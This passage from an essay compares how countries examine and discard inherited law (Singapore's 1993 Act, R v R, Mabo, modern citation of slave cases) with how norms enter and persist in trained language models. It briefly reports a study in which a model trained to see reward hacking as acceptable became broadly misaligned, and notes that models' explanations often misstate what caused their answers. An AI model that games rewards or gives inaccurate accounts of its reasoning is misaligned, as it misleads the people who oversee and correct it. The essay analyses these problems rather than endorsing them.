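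There is also little evidence that adaptation helps. Only Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan counted as receptive because of adaptation alone. Australia, Canada and New Zealand qualified because British settlers already knew English law, but this classification leaves out the Aboriginal and Māori peoples, who did not. Settlers also brought money, schooling and political connections, any of which could have produced better courts without familiar law.

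It is also hard to separate the transplant effect from the effect of OECD membership, because only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members, compared with 18 of the other 21. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that poor legal institutions may have kept countries out of the OECD. If so, controlling for membership would hide part of the transplant effect.

Graziadei considers the quality of such economic indicators a persistent problem, but agrees that how a country adopts a law seems to matter more than the law's content. The study does not settle the disagreement between Watson and Legrand, because ratings of corruption and investment risk don't show whether judges understood a borrowed rule the way its drafters did.

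## How inherited law is examined and removed, compared with a trained model

A country that has inherited foreign law can later review it and decide what to keep. Some legislatures have listed the foreign statutes still in force, and some courts have traced an old doctrine to its source and rejected it. They can do this because inherited law is written down, usually with names and dates. But lawyers also overlook a great deal of what they inherit, so their position is closer to a trained model's than these examples suggest.

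### Listing the statutes in force

Pennsylvania's legislature declared in 1777 that the common law, and the English statutes already in force in the province, would continue to apply. Like Virginia's convention, it did not name the statutes. Chief Justice Thomas McKean said in 1782 that an English statute from before the settlement of Pennsylvania applied only if it was convenient and suited the country, and that a later one applied only if it named the colonies. Anyone who wanted to rely on an old act still had to persuade a judge that it met McKean's test.

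In 1807 the legislature asked the judges of the state's Supreme Court which English statutes were in force, and which of those the state should put into its own statute book. The judges reported in December 1808, after searching centuries of English legislation. Some of the acts they listed dated from the thirteenth century. The report was advisory and repealed nothing, but it gave lawyers a list they could check. In 1817 Samuel Roberts published a digest of the statutes the judges had identified.

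Singapore's Parliament went further and made its list exclusive. A royal charter of 1826 had brought English law to the colony, and courts took this to include English statutes of general application passed by then. A provision from 1878 also required courts to decide many commercial disputes by the current law of England. New acts of the British Parliament could therefore become law in Singapore without a vote there, even after independence in 1965, and lawyers often disagreed about which ones had.

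The Application of English Law Act 1993 ended this arrangement after 167 years. A schedule lists the English acts that still apply, such as the Sale of Goods Act 1979, and how much of each applies. With narrow exceptions, no other English act is part of Singapore's law.

Neither list covers the common law. Singapore kept the English judge-made law it already had, as far as it suits local circumstances. A legislature can list statutes because each has a title, a date and a fixed wording, but a doctrine may be spread across hundreds of judgments and textbooks. Removing a doctrine usually requires somebody to challenge it in court.

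### Two doctrines that courts rejected

In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords considered whether a husband could be guilty of raping his wife. English lawyers had generally believed for about 250 years that he could not. Three weeks after his wife left him, the defendant had forced his way into her parents' house and tried to have sex with her against her will. He pleaded guilty to attempted rape after the trial judge ruled that separation could end a wife's consent, and then appealed.

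Lord Keith traced the rule to a sentence by Sir Matthew Hale, a judge whose *History of the Pleas of the Crown* was published in 1736, sixty years after his death. Hale wrote that a wife gives her consent on marriage and cannot take it back. Lord Keith found no similar statement by any earlier English commentator. Later writers repeated the rule, including Edward East in 1803 and John Archbold, who referred to Hale, in 1822. The main authority in Scotland was Baron Hume's 1797 treatise, and Hume probably followed Hale too. A lawyer in 1850 could have found the rule in four respected books without realising that they might all rest on one man's opinion.

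For more than 150 years after Hale's book appeared, no reported case examined whether he was right. Lord Keith said that the common law can change as society does, that marriage had become a partnership of equals, and that no reasonable person could now accept irrevocable consent. The other judges agreed and dismissed the appeal. A case summary, *H has no right to sexual intercourse with W*, quotes his conclusion that the supposed exemption "forms no part of the Law of England". In 1994 Parliament enacted a new definition of rape without the exemption.

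Overruling can also change how courts describe the past. The defendant complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the judges had made his act a crime after he committed it, and lost in 1995. In Australia, a man faced charges of raping his then wife in 1963, so in 2012 the High Court had to decide whether the common law still presumed a wife's consent in that year. Two judges dissented, but the majority held that if the exemption had ever been Australian law, it had ended by 1935.

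The same Australian court had rejected a much larger inherited doctrine in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). Eddie Koiki Mabo and other Meriam people claimed their traditional land on the Murray Islands, which Queensland had annexed in 1879. Under that doctrine, the Crown became the full owner of all land in Australia when it acquired sovereignty. Courts usually date sovereignty over the eastern part of the continent from the founding of New South Wales in 1788. Indigenous people therefore had no earlier land rights that a court could enforce.

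Justice Gerard Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, traced this doctrine through the decisions that supported it. In an 1889 decision, judges in London had described New South Wales as "practically unoccupied" when Britain annexed it. Brennan rejected that description and the assumption behind it, that Indigenous societies were too primitive to have rights in land. The court held, by six votes to one, that native title survives where a people has kept its connection with the land under its own laws and no government has validly extinguished the title. The Native Title Act 1993 then set up a procedure for claims.

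The court removed only part of the law Australia had inherited. Brennan would not adopt a rule that would "fracture the skeleton of principle" holding the legal system together. The judges did not question the Crown's sovereignty, and private owners kept the land that governments had validly granted them.

### Slave cases that courts still cite

Courts often cite an old decision without considering what the dispute was about. In *Citing Slavery* (2020), Simard studied modern citations of "slave cases", decisions in disputes involving enslaved people, often as the property at issue. The published reports of the fifteen slave states contain almost 11,000 such cases.

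Ziff (2023) explains in *Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice* that Simard collected every slave case he could find and reviewed the modern opinions that cited them. Simard found hundreds of such opinions from the previous three decades, from the United States Supreme Court, nearly every federal court of appeals, and courts in 30 states and the District of Columbia. In 80% of the citations, the court did not acknowledge the connection with slavery.

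One of Ziff's examples comes from North Carolina. In 2004 the state's Supreme Court ruled on estoppel, the doctrine that can stop someone from going back on an earlier position. It quoted an 1852 decision, *Armfield v. Moore*, which called estoppel the foundation of fair dealing "between man and man". The judges changed that phrase to "between persons", but did not mention that the property in dispute in the earlier case was an enslaved woman.

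Simard and his students have continued the search, and in *US laws created during slavery are still on the books* (The Conversation) he reports more than 12,000 slave cases and more than 40,000 decisions that cite them. Bicoy, Maxwell and colleagues also list slave cases from northern states, and other American courts have cited these northern cases at least 3,704 times.

Simard (2023), in *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, also tries to measure indirect influence. He took a random sample of 200 slave cases from before 1866 and found 19,798 decisions that cite a case citing one of them, or about 99 for each slave case. The rest is multiplication:

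11,000 slave cases × 99 = 1.09 million decisions, or 16% of the 6.7 million published

Slave cases and the decisions that cite them directly add another 1.6%, which brings the total to about 18%.

This estimate is probably too high because the same decision can be two steps away from several slave cases. Such overlaps become more common as the number of starting cases grows from 200 to 11,000, and the multiplication does not appear to correct for them. On the other hand, the databases miss some slave cases and some citations.

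A link between two cases is also weak evidence of influence, as Simard acknowledges, because a decision may cite a slave case on one point and later become well known for another. His comparison sample of 200 cases of all kinds from the same period led to 27,794 decisions at two steps. By the same arithmetic, 11,000 cases of all kinds would reach 23% of American decisions. The figures therefore support Simard's main point, that courts have treated slave cases much like other old cases, but they do not show that slavery shaped a fifth of American law.

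Commentators disagree about whether these citations do harm. *Citing Slavery in the BlueBook*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objected that a proposal to label slave cases confused legal authority with moral authority. According to Rebecca Zietlow's review for Jotwell, Simard takes the much stricter view that even routine slave cases are doubtful as law, because a court could not have ruled on the inheritance of enslaved people without treating them as property.

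The objection is convincing for a rule like estoppel, which has plenty of other support, but less so where slavery may have affected the rule itself. John Townshend of Maryland left a will that freed the people he had enslaved and gave them his property, because he believed God would punish him otherwise. His brother and nephew challenged it. In 1848 Maryland's highest court ruled in their favour and adopted the "insane delusion" rule, which lets a court reject part of a will that results from a deranged belief. American courts still apply the rule, and critics say it allows judges to override wishes they find strange.

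Even here, the influence of slavery is uncertain. The rule came from an English case of 1826, and a Delaware court had discussed it at length in 1838. Simard accepts that it may be impossible to prove slavery's influence on any particular case. Still, it is reasonable to suspect that judges in a society afraid of free Black people found it easier to call Townshend's belief deranged.

Simard's work has changed how some lawyers cite these cases. *The Bluebook*, the standard American guide to legal citation, now has a rule that writers should add a note such as "(enslaved party)". Ziff points out that the rule applies to academic writing but not to documents that lawyers and judges write for court. He wants courts to adopt it too, partly because a writer who has to add the note must first find out what the old case was about.

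### Judges and models compared

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo argues that judging has the same basic structure as aligning AI systems with human values. A judge with a new case looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it. A language model does something similar with patterns in its training text, so Caputo compares that text to precedent. When several outcomes fit the earlier decisions equally well, the judge chooses among them by considering justice or policy. Alignment similarly guides a model's choice of answer when several are plausible or when the most probable one would be harmful.

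Other scholars have stressed the differences. In 2018, before the current generation of chatbots, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt warned that using software to predict legal outcomes from data replaces legal argument with statistical simulation. Caputo himself notes that a judge gives reasons, which later judges can use when they treat her decision as precedent.

Caputo focuses mainly on how judges and models reach decisions, while the table compares how each inheritance can be examined and changed. The table's entries are inferences from the legal history and the experiments on models, and should not be attributed to Caputo.

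| Part | Inherited law | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lawmakers, judges and scholars choose, often on the record | Developers choose with the help of software, and most do not publish the details |
| Cut-off date | Determines which foreign statutes apply | Marks when the collection of text stopped |
| Test of local fit | Judges can reject a rule that does not suit the country | Developers can test for this, but nothing in next-token training does |
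| Citation | Judgments usually name their authorities | The weights hold no record of sources |
| Stated reasons | Public, and a higher court can reject them | Fluent, but often a poor guide to what caused the answer |
| Power to repeal | Legislatures and higher courts | The developer, mainly through further training |
| Who may object | A party to a case, who gets a ruling | Anyone can complain, but usually nobody has to answer |

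Inherited law and training text are most alike in how they are selected. A model does not choose its training corpus, just as a judge in colonial Singapore did not choose the English statutes she had to apply. In both cases, the people who chose may have had little in common with the people who live with the results. The Meriam people had no more say in the law that Queensland brought to their islands than the teacher in Manila has in whether a filter keeps her essay.

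Repetition can also give a rule authority in both law and a trained model. Hale's sentence gained authority as one textbook after another repeated it, much as seven copies of a sentence count seven times in a model's training loss. Lord Keith could undo this effect because he could read the books and knew their dates, but a model cannot check its own training text in this way.

Courts also rank authorities, which next-token training does not do. Suppose a corpus contains ninety pages that present Hale's rule as the law and ten that report its abolition. After 1991 an English court gives the ninety pages no weight, because one decision of the highest court outranks any number of textbooks. A model that matched the frequencies in this corpus would give the old rule a probability of 0.9 when the prompt contained no clue about the date.

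Real pages contain such clues, and a large model can easily learn that the rule ended in 1991. Learning that fact may not change everything else the model learned from the older pages, such as how to describe a wife who refuses her husband. Jose and Stastny's results give some reason for this worry. They tried to present reward hacking as acceptable, and their model learned the new description but still became broadly misaligned.

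Singapore's cut-off date of 1826 deliberately excluded later general statutes, and Parliament could replace the date with a list. A model's cut-off date excludes only what people wrote after the developer stopped collecting text, so anything older can still enter the corpus, including laws that legislatures repealed centuries ago.

The test of local fit is harder to compare. McKean's test let a judge in Pennsylvania reject an English act that made no sense there. Language models adjust their advice to the country in a prompt, as Borah and colleagues found, but this adjustment comes from the same training text and may repeat a stereotype about that country. A judge can also misunderstand local life, but the parties can correct her with evidence, as the Meriam people did by showing how they used and inherited their land.

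Precedent also differs from training text in how it affects a decision. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's point that precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. Such a judge knows what the earlier court decided and accepts that she must follow it, even though she thinks it was wrong. She could also distinguish the case by showing that it differs from the one before her, or explain why a higher court should overrule it. A training text affects a model's decisions by changing its weights, and the model has no separate opportunity to consider whether the text should have that effect.

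The comparison with precedent works better for text in a model's prompt than for its training text. Caputo mentions research by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang that tested whether past cases could guide decisions by people and language models. If a developer puts such cases in the prompt, the model can quote the one it relies on, and the developer can delete a bad one before the next question. But tests by Zhou and colleagues suggest that models often fail to identify which information changed their answer.

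### Removing a rule and removing a tendency

When a court overrules a decision, the decision loses its authority but people can still read it. Anyone can still read Hale's book, but a defendant in England can no longer rely on what he wrote about husbands. Ziff uses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of judges to novelists who each write a chapter of the same book. A new author has to continue the story but can treat some earlier lines as mistakes. Later authors can see which lines she rejected and why.

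Unlike an inherited law, a model's tendency to favour one custom over another is not written in a line that someone could mark for removal. A developer can delete pages from the corpus and train a new model, but thousands of other pages may teach the same thing. Further training can counter the tendency in an existing model but may leave it recoverable, as most of the supposedly unlearned facts were in Deeb and Roger's test.

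Developers write some rules for models as text, such as a constitution or the instructions in a system prompt. They can repeal an instruction in a prompt by deleting it, but deleting a sentence from a constitution does not change a model already trained on it.

Removal in law is also incomplete, even after a repeal. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865 but did not overrule the thousands of decisions about contracts and wills that slavery had produced. Later courts built on those decisions, and other courts cited the later rulings. Similarly, a developer who removes an old web page from the training data may keep newer text written by a language model that was trained on that page.

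The clearest difference is probably the right to object. The defendant in *R v R* did not want the law to change, but because he appealed, the judges had to decide whether Hale was right. Mabo and the other claimants began their case in 1982 and got a reasoned answer ten years later. People who dislike a norm in a language model have no comparable procedure. The writers who sued Anthropic could complain about copying, and a rejected job applicant may be able to sue an employer for discrimination, but in neither case would a court decide which norms a model should have.

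Some developers have consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. The participants had some influence over one experimental model, but nobody gained a right to challenge a norm later.

The legal right to object has often been very unequal too. Bicoy and colleagues note that enslaved people sometimes went to court to claim their freedom, but appeared more often as property in disputes between enslavers. The people most harmed by the rules in those cases had little chance to contest them as they developed.

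### Assumptions that judges do not cite

This contrast may overstate how well judges know the sources of their norms. A judge learns norms from her family, schooling and profession as well as from law reports, and she cannot list everything that influenced her. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote that he often reached a decision through a hunch and looked for the legal reasons afterwards. If many judges work this way, their stated reasons may be no more accurate about what caused their decisions than a model's explanation of its own answer.

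Slave cases support this objection. Simard suggests that some nineteenth-century judges were so committed to abstract legal language that they may not have realised how slavery affected their decisions. Modern judges who cite those cases may not know that slavery was involved. Hale's rule also lasted for generations among lawyers who could have looked up its source.

The objection is largely right about an individual judge. It is weaker against the legal system as a whole, because a judge's reasons are useful even if they did not cause her decision. A higher court can check whether they are consistent with the authorities she cites, and reverse her if they are not, without knowing what she was really thinking. A model's reasons can also be checked for errors, but correcting them in one conversation does not normally change what the model tells the next person.

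Published citations also let outsiders find what judges have missed. In 2024 Canada's chief justice, Richard Wagner, described the Supreme Court's pre-1970 decisions as of minimal legal interest. Warchuk's *Do Pre-1970 Precedents Still Matter?* counted citations and found such cases in more than half of the court's recent decisions. Simard could likewise show that courts were ignoring slavery without having to question any judge. Someone still has to do this work, and the fact that Hale's rule lasted so long shows how easily everyone can assume that someone else has done it.

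Citations cannot reveal an assumption that judges never wrote down. If the Maryland judges thought Townshend deranged partly because he wanted to free people, but did not say so in writing, historians can only argue this from circumstances. They cannot rerun the case in a state without slavery to see whether the decision changes, but researchers who study language models can run comparable experiments. Hofmann and colleagues could give a model the same message in two dialects and compare its responses, and Tice and colleagues could train models on corpora with different text about AI.
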